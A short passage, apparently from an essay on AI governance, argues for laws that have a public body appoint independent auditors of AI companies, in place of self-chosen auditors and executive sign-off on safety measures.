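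The case for binding rules on who checks seems stronger. In a chemical plant, the optimiser can't adjust the system that shuts it down. Under the White House accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, and under the February version of Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and another officer make the final decision on whether its safety measures are adequate. A law could have a public body appoint the auditors and let them publish their conclusions without the company's permission.
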